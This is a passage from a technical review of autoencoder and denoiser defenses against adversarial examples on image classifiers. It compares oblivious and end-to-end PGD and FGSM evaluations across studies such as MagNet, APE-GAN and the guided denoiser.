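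*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much PGD missed. In its tests on Fashion-MNIST, the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, left an undefended ResNet-34 image classifier with 3.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.1.

There are several possible reasons for the plateau:

- The steps may have been too few or too small to use a larger budget. But on MNIST, PGD kept improving until about ε = 0.25. If the settings were the same for both datasets, its reach was probably at least 0.2, and a short reach can't explain a plateau that starts at 0.10.
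- The classifier may have been so confident on about 29% of the images that the gradient rounded to zero. FGSM would fail on them too, yet it left only 4.4% accuracy at ε = 1.0. This explanation therefore requires the classifier in the PGD tests to have been the more confident of the two, which its higher clean accuracy makes plausible.
- The step size may have grown with ε and become too large.

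Without the attack settings, we can't tell which of these is right. In each case, the flat defended curve on Fashion-MNIST provides little evidence about how well the defense works at larger budgets, because the larger budgets made the attack little or no stronger.

The MNIST attack looks better. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), 20-step PGD left a small undefended MNIST network with 32.5% accuracy at ε = 0.15, while Waghela and colleagues' PGD left theirs with 4.2%. The networks differ, but nothing here suggests that Waghela and colleagues' attack was weak on the undefended MNIST classifier. Above ε = 0.25, undefended accuracy is too close to zero to show whether the perturbations kept growing.

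The defended MNIST figures still have a problem, because accuracy is higher on attacked images (93.0% to 93.4% for ε from 0.05 to 0.15) than on clean ones (92.0%). A perturbation of zero is always within the budget, so true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The autoencoder apparently handles attacked images better than clean ones, which makes sense if it was trained only on attacked images.

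These problems are easy to check for. *AERIAL* (2026), a study of networks that classify EEG recordings of brain activity, reports the same accuracy, 37.36%, under PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps at one budget. On the full test set, PGD was at least as strong as FGSM at all four budgets, and the gap widened as the budget grew.

### Why does defended accuracy rise under larger FGSM budgets?

Defended MNIST accuracy under FGSM rises from 86.1% at ε = 0.6 to 87.9% at ε = 0.8. On Fashion-MNIST it rises from 65.6% at ε = 0.5 to 71.8% at ε = 0.9, which is higher than at ε = 0.1. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so FGSM must be missing perturbations that would work.

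At ε = 0.5 and above, even an attacker who ignores the autoencoder can replace every image with the same grey square, which limits true accuracy to about 10%. The measured accuracies of 87.0% and 65.6% at ε = 0.5 are therefore too high by roughly 77 and 56 points.

The autoencoder may have learned to recognize FGSM's own pattern. Waghela and colleagues did not test this, so it is an inference, but simple arithmetic supports it. FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, up or down. MNIST pixels are nearly all black (0) or white (1). If the attack also clips values to the range from 0 to 1, each pixel can take only a few values:

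| ε | A black pixel becomes | A white pixel becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 or 0.3 | 0.7 or 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 or 0.8 | 0.2 or 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 or 0.9 | 0.1 or 1 |
| 1.0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

At ε = 0.8, a pixel with the value 0.8 must have been black, and one with the value 0.2 must have been white. A person would find the image very hard to read, but a network that had learned these rules could restore it almost perfectly. At 0.5, a mid-grey pixel could have been either colour. At 0.9, a black pixel raised to 0.9 is close in value to a white pixel left at 1, and at 1.0 the two colours become indistinguishable. Defended MNIST accuracy roughly follows this pattern. It dips slightly around 0.6, recovers up to 0.8 and collapses at 1.0.

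The results at ε = 1.0 suggest that the autoencoder also uses class information in the perturbation itself. At this budget, clipping leaves nothing of the original pixel values, and the attacked image is only a map of the gradient's signs. Yet defended accuracy is still 35.7% on MNIST and 46.1% on Fashion-MNIST, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Using the perturbation this way would be a form of label leaking in which the autoencoder, rather than the classifier, picks up the label information. It could also help explain the high accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.9, where clipping has destroyed most of the grey tones.

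A classifier without an autoencoder can produce a similar curve. *SORA* (2026) tested a network trained on FGSM images. Its accuracy under FGSM was 38.2% at ε = 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 41.2% at 17/255. Its accuracy under PGD never exceeded 0.2%.

If this explanation is right, an attacker who knew nothing about the autoencoder could still defeat it by accident with a less regular perturbation. Moving each pixel by a random fraction of ε would blur the values in the table. Giving PGD images to the autoencoder for FGSM images, and vice versa, would test the idea.

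### A second paper with almost the same figures

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, by Shreyasi Mandal, appeared eight months before the paper by Waghela and colleagues. It also places a convolutional autoencoder with noise in its code in front of VGG16, and uses the same two datasets and attacks. The undefended accuracies, in percent, are remarkably close:

| Undefended test | Mandal | Waghela and colleagues |
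|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 72.74 | 72.78 |
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.7 | 16.10 | 16.11 |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.05 | 61.30 | 61.35 |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.15 | 4.18 | 4.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.05 | 31.50 | 31.53 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.20 | 29.40 | 29.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean, in the PGD tests | 92.06 | 96.03 |

At every attack setting the papers share, the figures differ by less than one percentage point. Separately trained networks would not normally agree this closely, particularly when their clean accuracies differ by four points. The two studies may share code or trained classifiers, so Mandal's results are only weak independent confirmation, and the Fashion-MNIST plateau at 29% probably has the same cause in both.

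Mandal reports defended accuracy at only one budget per attack, so the results don't show how accuracy changes as the budget grows. Under PGD at ε = 0.15, defended accuracy is 94.1% on MNIST and 72.9% on Fashion-MNIST, within three points of the later paper's results. Under FGSM at ε = 0.60, it is 92.1% and 73.9%, six to seven points higher than in the later paper. Mandal acknowledges that the defense assumes a specific attack, such as FGSM at ε = 0.60. Training and testing at the same budget could explain the difference.

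Mandal also compares the autoencoder with two defenses trained only on clean images. Under FGSM at ε = 0.60 on MNIST, Defense-GAN reached 85.3% and PuVAE 81.3%. The comparison favours the autoencoder because it was trained on the attack used in the test. At that budget, true robust accuracy can't exceed about 10% for any of the three defenses.

### Traffic signs, photographs and object detection

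Studies on other data mostly report one or two budgets instead of a full curve. Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, used photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign. Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, trained an MNIST autoencoder mainly on random noise, then for two passes on attacked images. Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, used ImageNet. Pramanick and colleagues used a transformer denoiser that also receives the image's coarse and fine detail as separate inputs.

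All budgets in the table are on the 0-to-1 scale except the one for ImageNet, and accuracies are in percent:

| Study and data | Attack and budget | Steps | Network that supplied the gradients | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinović and colleagues, road signs | PGD, 0.03 | not given | classifier | – | about 30 points higher |
| the same | FGSM, 0.04 | 1 | classifier | – | about 10 points higher |
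| Goel, MNIST | FGSM, 0.1 | 1 | classifier, as far as the description shows | 23 | 84 |
| the same | PGD, 0.1 and 0.3 combined | not given | the same | 20 | 65 |
| Pramanick and colleagues, MNIST | PGD, 0.2 | not given | not given | 9.7 | 98.4 |
| the same, Fashion-MNIST | PGD, 0.1 | not given | not given | – | 88.6 |
| the same, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.05 | not given | not given | – | 83.3 |
| Folz and colleagues, ImageNet | basic iterative method, up to 8 (0 to 255) | 10 | classifier | 0.0 | 0.0 |

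Reconstruction does not always remove what an oblivious attacker adds, as a result on ImageNet shows. Folz and colleagues trained an autoencoder on about 100 million photographs, then adjusted its decoder with gradients from the classifier so that the reconstructions would keep exactly the information the classifier uses. They computed perturbations on the bare ResNet-50 and passed the attacked images through the autoencoder. When the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was 5% of the image's, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 0.0%, the same accuracy as without the defense.

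Folz and colleagues explain that gradients from the classifier point to features the classifier uses, which the autoencoder had learned to preserve. FGSM perturbations also passed through. The Carlini–Wagner attack worked less well, perhaps because it fits its perturbations too closely to the bare classifier. They present this test as simulating an especially hostile attacker who has found a way around the defense, although the attacker does not need to know that the autoencoder exists.

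The autoencoders that did well against oblivious attacks changed the image more. Waghela and colleagues' model lost 26 points of clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, while Folz and colleagues designed theirs to lose none. *Keep It Real* describes the same trade-off for image compression.

A simple defense can fail abruptly as ε grows, even against an oblivious attack. One defense Goel tested turns every pixel above 30% brightness white and every other pixel black. Its accuracy was 91% at ε = 0.1 but 5% at ε = 0.3, where the attack can lift black background pixels to the threshold. An autoencoder has no single threshold, so it would probably fail more gradually. Accuracy with Goel's autoencoder still fell from 84% under FGSM to 65% under PGD, well below the 90% or more that Waghela and colleagues measured at the same PGD budgets. This is probably because Goel's autoencoder was trained on few attacked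 images, though its very small code, of 16 numbers, may also have contributed.

On road signs, the autoencoder helped most at intermediate budgets. Martinović and colleagues tested values of ε up to 0.1, over which FGSM lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.8% to 25.5%. They consider the autoencoder's ten-point gain against FGSM inadequate for autonomous vehicles. PGD lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy more than FGSM did, but the autoencoder recovered more of the loss, which again fits the idea that PGD's perturbations transfer less well. Their PGD formula uses ε itself as the step size. If their code does the same, the steps are very coarse and the attack is probably weaker than it could be.

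They also tried using an autoencoder to detect attacks. One version, which works on the classifier's internal features, detected every attacked sign at ε = 0.1 but also flagged about 70% of clean ones. They consider this acceptable because a false alarm only makes the vehicle more cautious, but a system that flags most clean signs would be hard to use.

The high figures from Pramanick and colleagues warrant more caution because the team retrained the classifier on denoised attacked images, which accounts for about 8 to 10 points of their PGD accuracy. Without retraining, PGD accuracy is 89.8% on MNIST, 78.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 74.8% on CIFAR-10.

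Pramanick and colleagues do not say which network their attacks targeted. In their tests, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had 61.7% accuracy under FGSM and 64.8% under PGD at ε = 0.05, or about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale. PGD appears weaker than FGSM, and both accuracies are well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured for their own adversarially trained network at the smaller budget of 8. Both discrepancies would make sense if Pramanick and colleagues had computed their perturbations on an undefended classifier and reused them against every defense.

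The results are less encouraging for object detection. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) added Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture, to 999 street scenes. This attack requires no gradients and no knowledge of the detector or the defense. It lowered the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and locating objects, from 0.289 to 0.164. A one-layer autoencoder trained only on clean images raised the score to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. On a stricter version of the score that requires precise outlines, the autoencoder slightly lowered the result, probably because it blurred fine detail. They tested only one noise setting, so we don't know how the result depends on the budget.

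An autoencoder can also help against some attacks while making others easier. *Q-MALDetect* (2026) tested one in front of a network that recognizes malicious programs from images of their files. PGD evaded the undefended network 52.3% of the time. The autoencoder reduced this to 27.3%, and adversarial training reduced it to 5.7%. With the autoencoder in place, the network relied more on the part of the file containing the program's code, and attacks on that part became more successful.

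### When is an oblivious attacker realistic?

An attacker is most plausibly unaware of the autoencoder when they get no feedback and are not targeting one system in particular. For example, someone might perturb images against a popular public classifier and upload them to many websites, hoping to pass their filters. A site that runs the same classifier behind a private autoencoder would then face an oblivious attack. So would a system that receives images perturbed to fool a different network. Goel points out that such perturbations often still work.

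An attacker who can try again is much less likely to remain unaware of the autoencoder. A person who can submit images and see the answers will notice that the first attack failed. Anyone can buy a car and study how it reads road signs. The training data for most of the autoencoders above are also public, so an attacker who suspects such a defense could build a similar one and practise on it. Accuracy against oblivious attacks is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in these cases.

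Even where the threat is realistic, a defender has to weigh it against the loss of accuracy on clean images. Suppose an attacker perturbs a share q of all inputs with PGD at ε = 0.10, and the rest are clean. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures of Waghela and colleagues give these overall accuracies, in percent:

- without the autoencoder: 96.0 − 66.6q
- with the autoencoder: 70.5 − 0.3q

The autoencoder improves overall accuracy only if q, the share of images attacked, is above about 0.39. On MNIST, where reconstruction reduces accuracy on clean images less, the threshold is about 0.09. A defender who cares much more about errors on attacked images than about errors on clean ones would accept a lower threshold. Running time is a smaller concern, since Waghela and colleagues report about a millisecond or less per image in nearly all their tests.

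A fair test of this threat would also use the strongest attack available to someone who doesn't know about the autoencoder. It would combine FGSM, PGD, perturbations designed to transfer between networks, and changes that need no gradients. At ε = 0.4, for example, an attacker can raise black pixels to 0.4 and lower white ones to 0.6, which leaves a digit with a fifth of its contrast. None of the MNIST studies above reports such a test.

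## What happens when PGD attacks the autoencoder and the classifier together?

Accuracy usually collapses when PGD computes gradients through both an ordinary autoencoder and the classifier. On MNIST, the autoencoder can still help a lot at small perturbation budgets, but the benefit almost disappears at the usual budget of about 0.3 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

### The gradient of the combined network

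Write ℓ(u) for the classifier's loss on an image u, with the true label fixed. The defended system classifies the reconstruction r(x), so its loss is L(x) = ℓ(r(x)). A change to one input pixel xⱼ alters every pixel of the reconstruction a little, and each of those changes affects the loss. The chain rule adds up the effects:

∂L/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂uᵢ) · (∂rᵢ/∂xⱼ), with ∂ℓ/∂uᵢ taken at u = r(x).

For all pixels at once, this becomes

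∇L(x) = J(x)ᵀ ∇ℓ(r(x)),

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂rᵢ/∂xⱼ.

An oblivious attack instead follows ∇ℓ(x), the classifier's gradient at x, although the classifier receives only the reconstruction of x. This gradient leaves out J, which describes how changes to x affect the reconstruction. If the autoencoder has a 64-number bottleneck, J has rank at most 64, so the end-to-end gradient lies entirely in the few directions that alter the code. The oblivious gradient may lie mostly in directions that the autoencoder discards.

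J has 614,656 entries for an MNIST image and about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image, but backpropagation never has to build it. It computes ∇ℓ at the reconstruction and then continues backwards through the decoder and the encoder, as in autoencoder training. In code, the attacker replaces g(x) with g(r(x)), and PGD needs no other change. The projection still applies to x + δ, because the budget limits the image the attacker submits, not the reconstruction. Each step takes somewhat longer because there are more layers.

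Two pixels are enough to show the difference. Let a and b be the changes to their values, and let the classifier's loss be a + 3b. Suppose that in natural images one pixel always brightens by as much as the other darkens, and that the autoencoder projects every input onto that pattern:

r(a, b) = ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

The oblivious gradient is (1, 3), so the attack moves to (ε, ε). This would raise the bare classifier's loss by 4ε, but the autoencoder maps the point to (0, 0), so the loss doesn't change. Substituting r into the loss gives b − a for the combined system. Its gradient is (−1, 1), so the attack moves to (−ε, ε), which the autoencoder leaves unchanged. The autoencoder therefore halves the worst-case loss increase from 4ε to 2ε, but a test with only the oblivious attack would suggest that it had removed the threat.

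### The combined network can be easier to fool

Gu and Rigazio pointed out in 2014 that an attacker can always backpropagate through preprocessing and find new perturbations. Their experiments on MNIST used an attack that minimizes a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a chosen wrong label, so unlike PGD, it has no fixed budget. They set the weight so that the attack fooled the network at least 99% of the time, and measured the average distortion it needed.

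Against perturbations computed on a classifier alone, their autoencoders cut the error rate from about 100% to between 2% and 9%, even when the perturbations came from a different classifier than the ones used in training. They then joined each autoencoder to its classifier and attacked the combination:

| Classifier | Average distortion, classifier alone | Average distortion, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
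| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 |

Attackers needed only 40% to 59% as much distortion to fool the combined networks as to fool the classifiers alone, so the defense made the attack easier for anyone who knew about it. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has more "blind-spots" because it is trained without any knowledge of the classification task. They found the same weakness in an autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise, and thought imperfect training was probably the cause in that case.

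A nonlinear autoencoder can have this effect because it can lengthen a perturbation, which a linear projection that leaves clean images intact never does. Suppose natural images take only two values in some direction, −1 and 1, equally often, and the defender trains the autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best denoiser is then r(x) = tanh(4x). Its slope at x = 1 is about 0.005, so it removes nearly all of a small perturbation there. But at x = 0 the slope is 4, and for any x between about −0.33 and 0.33 the denoiser enlarges small differences. In many dimensions, an attacker may find such a steep region much closer to the image. Gu and Rigazio did not measure slopes, so this is only one possible mechanism for their result.

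### MagNet and APE-GAN

Meng and Chen themselves reported that MagNet fails when the attacker knows its parameters. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, directly on their reformer, and every perturbation it produced fooled the system. They therefore proposed choosing at random among eight autoencoders.

On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen tested every pairing of the autoencoder the attacker used with the one the defender used. Accuracy was 0.0% or 0.1% when the two were the same and between 90.5% and 94.1% when they differed. When the defender chose at random, it was 80% to 82%, about what one would expect if the attacker guesses right one time in eight. But the perturbations were barely large enough to fool one autoencoder, with no extra margin that might have fooled another. Meng and Chen also removed the detectors for this test because the attack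 could not handle them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, built a stronger attack for someone who knows how MagNet works but not its parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a single perturbation that fooled all of them:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · Σⱼ (classification loss through reformer j) + d · Σⱼ (amount by which detector j's score exceeds its threshold).

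They tuned c and d by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent. To improve transfer, they required the wrong class to score higher than the others by a margin. They also made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. They then tested the perturbations on a MagNet with different autoencoders.

They also attacked APE-GAN, which uses a generator trained on FGSM images to turn attacked images back into clean-looking ones. Here they had full access and simply ran the usual attack on the generator and the classifier together. The table gives averages over 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target:

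| Defense and dataset | Success rate | ℓ2 distortion, no defense | ℓ2 distortion, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN, MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Both defenses increase the distortion the attacker needs by 6% to 67%. On CIFAR-10 this makes little practical difference. The average perturbation that fools MagNet is still smaller than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, even though the attacker has to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class.

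An attacker may not need to know that MagNet is in use. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations on the bare classifier with an attack that also penalizes the sum of the pixel changes, which concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most. About 90% of the perturbed images got past MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. However, Lu and colleagues had to train their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce its published accuracy. Knowing about the defense still helps an attacker use smaller perturbations. Theirs had average ℓ2 sizes of about 2.8 on MNIST and 0.8 on CIFAR-10, while Carlini and Wagner needed only 2.25 and 0.45, even though Lu and colleagues had the easier goal of causing any wrong answer.

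In the APE-GAN experiment, the generator also made the perturbation bigger, which is hard to explain with the usual account of reconstruction. The attacked images were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before reconstruction and 5.8 after it, and faint lines in the attacked images became more pronounced. An end-to-end attack searches for inputs that reconstruction moves further from the original instead of back towards it.

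*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that reconstruction seldom restores the original image. It maps how several purifiers respond to small changes at each point of an image. The purifiers smoothed or redirected the perturbation in most places and removed it completely in only a few. A redirected perturbation may be harmless if the attacker did not plan for the redirection, but an attacker who uses the end-to-end gradient accounts for it.

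### The guided denoiser on ImageNet

The high-level guided denoiser is a clear test case because it did very well against attackers who ignored it. An ensemble based on it came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where organizers ran every team's attacks against every defense. Liao and colleagues reported 75.2% accuracy against attacks at ε = 4 and 69.2% at ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 76.2% on clean images. They called these attacks "white-box", but noted that "oblivious" would be the correct term.

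The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so PGD can compute gradients through it with the chain rule. At ε = 2/255, Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy with this denoiser when they computed perturbations on the classifier alone, and 0% when they ran PGD on the denoiser and the classifier together.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the test with the original code and trained weights. PGD "with no modification" again reduced accuracy to 0%, at ε = 4/255, and could also make the system give any wrong answer the attacker chose. True robust accuracy never rises with the budget, so it must also be 0% at ε = 16/255, where the oblivious test gave 69.2%.

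Athalye and Carlini argue that security against oblivious attacks is not useful in practice. That claim is too strong when attackers are unaware of the defense, but here the accuracy under oblivious attacks was useless for predicting the worst case.

### How accuracy falls as the budget grows

Most of these tests use a single budget or none. Kim and colleagues tested two budgets per dataset and took all gradients through both networks. Their autoencoder has three convolutional layers on each side, and they trained it to minimize squared pixel error. It stands in front of LeNet-5, a small classifier, for MNIST and VGG16 for CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in percent:

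| Dataset | ε (0 to 255) | ε (0 to 1) | FGSM, classifier alone | FGSM, with autoencoder | PGD, classifier alone | PGD, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 0.078 | 69.9 | 89.0 | 30.6 | 71.2 |
| MNIST | 80 | 0.314 | 2.2 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.020 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.039 | 15.2 | 21.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The autoencoder barely changes accuracy on clean images, which is 98.3% on MNIST and 88.3% on CIFAR-10 with it in place. Under PGD, it raises accuracy on MNIST by about 41 percentage points at the smaller perturbation budget but only 2.5 at the larger one. On CIFAR-10, the gains are 2.6 and 0.4 points, respectively.

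PGD is far stronger than FGSM, as it usually is, when the attacker computes both perturbations on the combined autoencoder and classifier. At a budget of 80 on MNIST, a study that used only FGSM would report 50% accuracy, even if it took gradients through both networks. In the oblivious tests of Waghela and colleagues, by contrast, FGSM reduced defended accuracy more than PGD did.

### Is the remaining benefit real?

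Kim and colleagues argue that autoencoders have some robustness of their own, which does not come from gradient masking. Part of their evidence is a set of transfer attacks. Transferred perturbations often beat direct ones when a defense only masks its gradients, but here they did much worse. These are the results for PGD, as percentages classified correctly:

| Network that supplied the gradients | MNIST, ε = 80, classifier alone | MNIST, ε = 80, with autoencoder | CIFAR-10, ε = 10, classifier alone | CIFAR-10, ε = 10, with autoencoder |
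|---|---|---|---|---|
| the attacked system itself | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| a separate network with the same structure | 1.1 | 71.9 | 18.3 | 44.9 |
| a different kind of network | 65.6 | 81.4 | 28.6 | 49.5 |

Adding the autoencoder to two defenses that do rely on masking raised accuracy under both direct and transferred attacks. If the autoencoder also worked by masking, it should not have helped against transferred attacks.

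Another experiment looked for the source of the robustness. They trained an MNIST classifier on the output of an encoder, and trained the encoder for classification and reconstruction at once:

total loss = classification loss + λ · reconstruction loss.

Under PGD at ε = 20/255, accuracy rose from 28.8% with λ = 0 to 39.9% with λ = 4. At 50/255, it rose from 0.02% to 0.51%. Larger values of λ lowered accuracy again, probably because the network then neglected classification. Kim and colleagues conclude that reconstruction favours features that are less sensitive to attack, because an autoencoder learns without class labels while attackers exploit class information.

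Gu and Rigazio had used the same fact to explain the opposite finding, arguing that training without the classification task leaves the autoencoder with extra weak points. Both explanations could be right for their own networks. Gu and Rigazio trained their main autoencoder on attacked images, which rewards it for changing its input sharply when it detects a perturbation. Kim and colleagues trained theirs only to reproduce images through a reduced code, so it is closer to the linear projection, which can only help.

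However, some of their own figures point to masking. They also ran DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest wrong answer. DeepFool has no perturbation budget, so it should eventually succeed on almost every image. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy to 0.9% without the autoencoder but only to 37.7% with it. PGD fooled all but 2.5% of images within a budget of 80/255, so DeepFool must have failed on at least 35% of images even though a successful perturbation exists within that budget. At least for this attack, the autoencoder hid harmful perturbations without removing them.

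The 71.2% at ε = 20/255 could be too high for a similar reason. Kim and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps, the step size or the number of restarts. They also write that the autoencoder made gradients smaller on MNIST and acknowledge that this may have contributed to the result. The transfer tests offer limited reassurance because each took its gradients from a single network. Meng and Chen found that attacks transferred equally poorly between single autoencoders, but Carlini and Wagner overcame this by attacking 32 autoencoders at once.

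The autoencoder probably gives a real but small benefit, which can look large at a single budget. Suppose it forces the attacker to use perturbations 1.4 times as large, which is about what Carlini and Wagner measured for MagNet on MNIST. Defended accuracy at ε = 20/255 would then equal the bare classifier's accuracy at about 14/255. Because the bare classifier's accuracy falls from 98% to 31% between 0 and 20/255, this shift could easily add 40 points. At 80/255, defended accuracy would equal the bare classifier's accuracy at about 57/255, which is probably close to zero.

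Adversarial training preserves much more accuracy than autoencoder preprocessing at similar perturbation budgets. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept about 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

### Denoising autoencoders on three datasets

Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, trained autoencoders to remove Gaussian noise of varying strength and gave them connections that carry detail around the bottleneck. Their main proposal adjusts the image step by step to reduce its reconstruction error, which makes the gradient harder to compute. For comparison, they tested the simpler method of passing the autoencoder's output straight to the classifier.

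They designed two attacks on their own defense. Counter-attack A runs PGD through the autoencoder and the classifier. Counter-attack B adds the reconstruction error to the attacker's loss, so that the attacked image looks like a clean one to the autoencoder. These are the results for the simpler method, in percent:

| Dataset | Clean | PGD on the classifier alone | Counter-attack A | Counter-attack B |
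|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.3 | 91.2 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0 | 36.7 | 19.9 | 27.5 |
| ImageNet | 94.6 | about 90 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

On MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale leaves the undefended classifier with 12.9% accuracy, so the autoencoder again helps considerably when the perturbation is small. This agrees fairly well with the 71.2% that Kim and colleagues found at 0.078.

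On ImageNet, accuracy fell from about 90% to 13.4%. This result is worse than it looks, because Kalaria and colleagues tested only images that the classifier had originally got right and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's ten best guesses.

The paper doesn't state the budgets for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet counter-attacks, and its formula for counter-attack A contains only the classifier. However, the paper describes the attack as going through the autoencoder, and the ImageNet result supports this, since perturbations computed on the classifier alone did little damage. The defense's designers ran these attacks themselves, so a more determined attacker might do better.

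### Oblivious and end-to-end accuracy at similar budgets

The gap between oblivious and end-to-end attacks is largest on MNIST. Waghela and colleagues measured 90.3% accuracy behind their autoencoder under an oblivious PGD attack with a budget of 0.30, while Kim and colleagues measured 2.5% under an end-to-end PGD attack with a budget of 0.314. These budgets differ by less than four brightness steps out of 255.

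We can't attribute the whole 88-point gap to the attack, because the classifiers differ (VGG16 and LeNet-5) and only Waghela and colleagues trained their autoencoder on attacked images. Training on PGD images might also help an autoencoder against an end-to-end attack, although Gu and Rigazio's results give little reason to expect it.

Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem, and they show gaps nearly as large. The guided denoiser scored both 75% and 0% with the same weights. At a fixed perturbation budget, the MNIST autoencoder of Kim and colleagues scored 81.4% when the gradients came from a different kind of network and 2.5% when they came from the defended system. Differences in what the attacker knew also seem likely to explain most of the 88-point gap.

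The gap also depends on the budget. In Kalaria and colleagues' MNIST experiment, it is only 11 points at a budget of 0.1. At very small budgets both attacks fail, and at very large ones even an oblivious attacker can erase the image. At budgets in between, accuracy under the oblivious attack can stay nearly flat while accuracy under the end-to-end attack falls to zero. An oblivious test is therefore most misleading at the budgets that studies of large perturbations usually emphasize.

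### Attacks on the reconstruction error

PGD can also target detectors like MagNet's, because a reconstruction error or a probability score is a function of the input too.

Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that uses PixelCNN, the model used in PixelDefend. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD images at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They then added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards high probability under PixelCNN. The detector caught none of the resulting images, and PixelCNN assigned them higher probability than the originals. This is strong evidence that harmful perturbations need not push an image away from natural ones, at least as measured by PixelCNN.

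The same oversight occurs outside image recognition. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) studies networks that identify types of radio signal. It points out that an earlier defense with an autoencoder detector had been tested only against attacks on the classifier. For a fairer comparison, it runs PGD until the classifier is wrong and the reconstruction error is below the alarm threshold.

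PGD can raise the reconstruction error as well as lower it. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) studied detectors of AI-generated pictures. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which reproduces the generator's own pictures more accurately than photographs. The detectors therefore treat a low reconstruction error as a sign of a fake, so a forger wants to raise it.

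They ran 20 steps of PGD with two different losses. One is the distance between the codes of the original and the perturbed image:

‖E(x) − E(x + δ)‖₂,

where E is the encoder. The other is the perceptual difference between the perturbed image and its reconstruction, which requires gradients through the decoder as well. They tested three detectors on 300 generated pictures and 100 photographs, with budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. Performance generally fell as the budget grew, and by 3/255 or 4/255 the detectors were no better than guessing. The second loss was the more effective one. Perturbations computed on one generator's autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another's.

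These systems have no classifier to protect, so the result is not direct evidence about accuracy behind a defense. But it shows that a change of three or four brightness steps can control how well a large modern autoencoder reproduces an image. When the generator is open source, the forger also has the autoencoder's weights, so a defender cannot keep them secret.

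## What if the reconstruction is random or cannot be differentiated?

End-to-end PGD needs a useful gradient through the reconstruction, and some defenses don't provide one. Gradients tend to vanish or explode over the long searches in Defense-GAN and PixelDefend. The rounding in JPEG and other compression methods makes gradients zero or undefined, and noise in an autoencoder's latent code changes them from run to run.

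A random or non-differentiable reconstruction can stop PGD without removing any harmful perturbations. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, and an attacker brightens each pixel by 0.03. If the original values are evenly spread, about 30% of the pixels cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.1, while the rest round to the same value as before. The average change is still 0.03, so a linear classifier's score shifts about as much as it would without the rounding. In this case, rounding only prevents PGD from using the gradient to find the perturbation. On an image with only pure black and white pixels, however, the same rounding removes any change smaller than 0.05.

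### BPDA: a substitute for the backward pass

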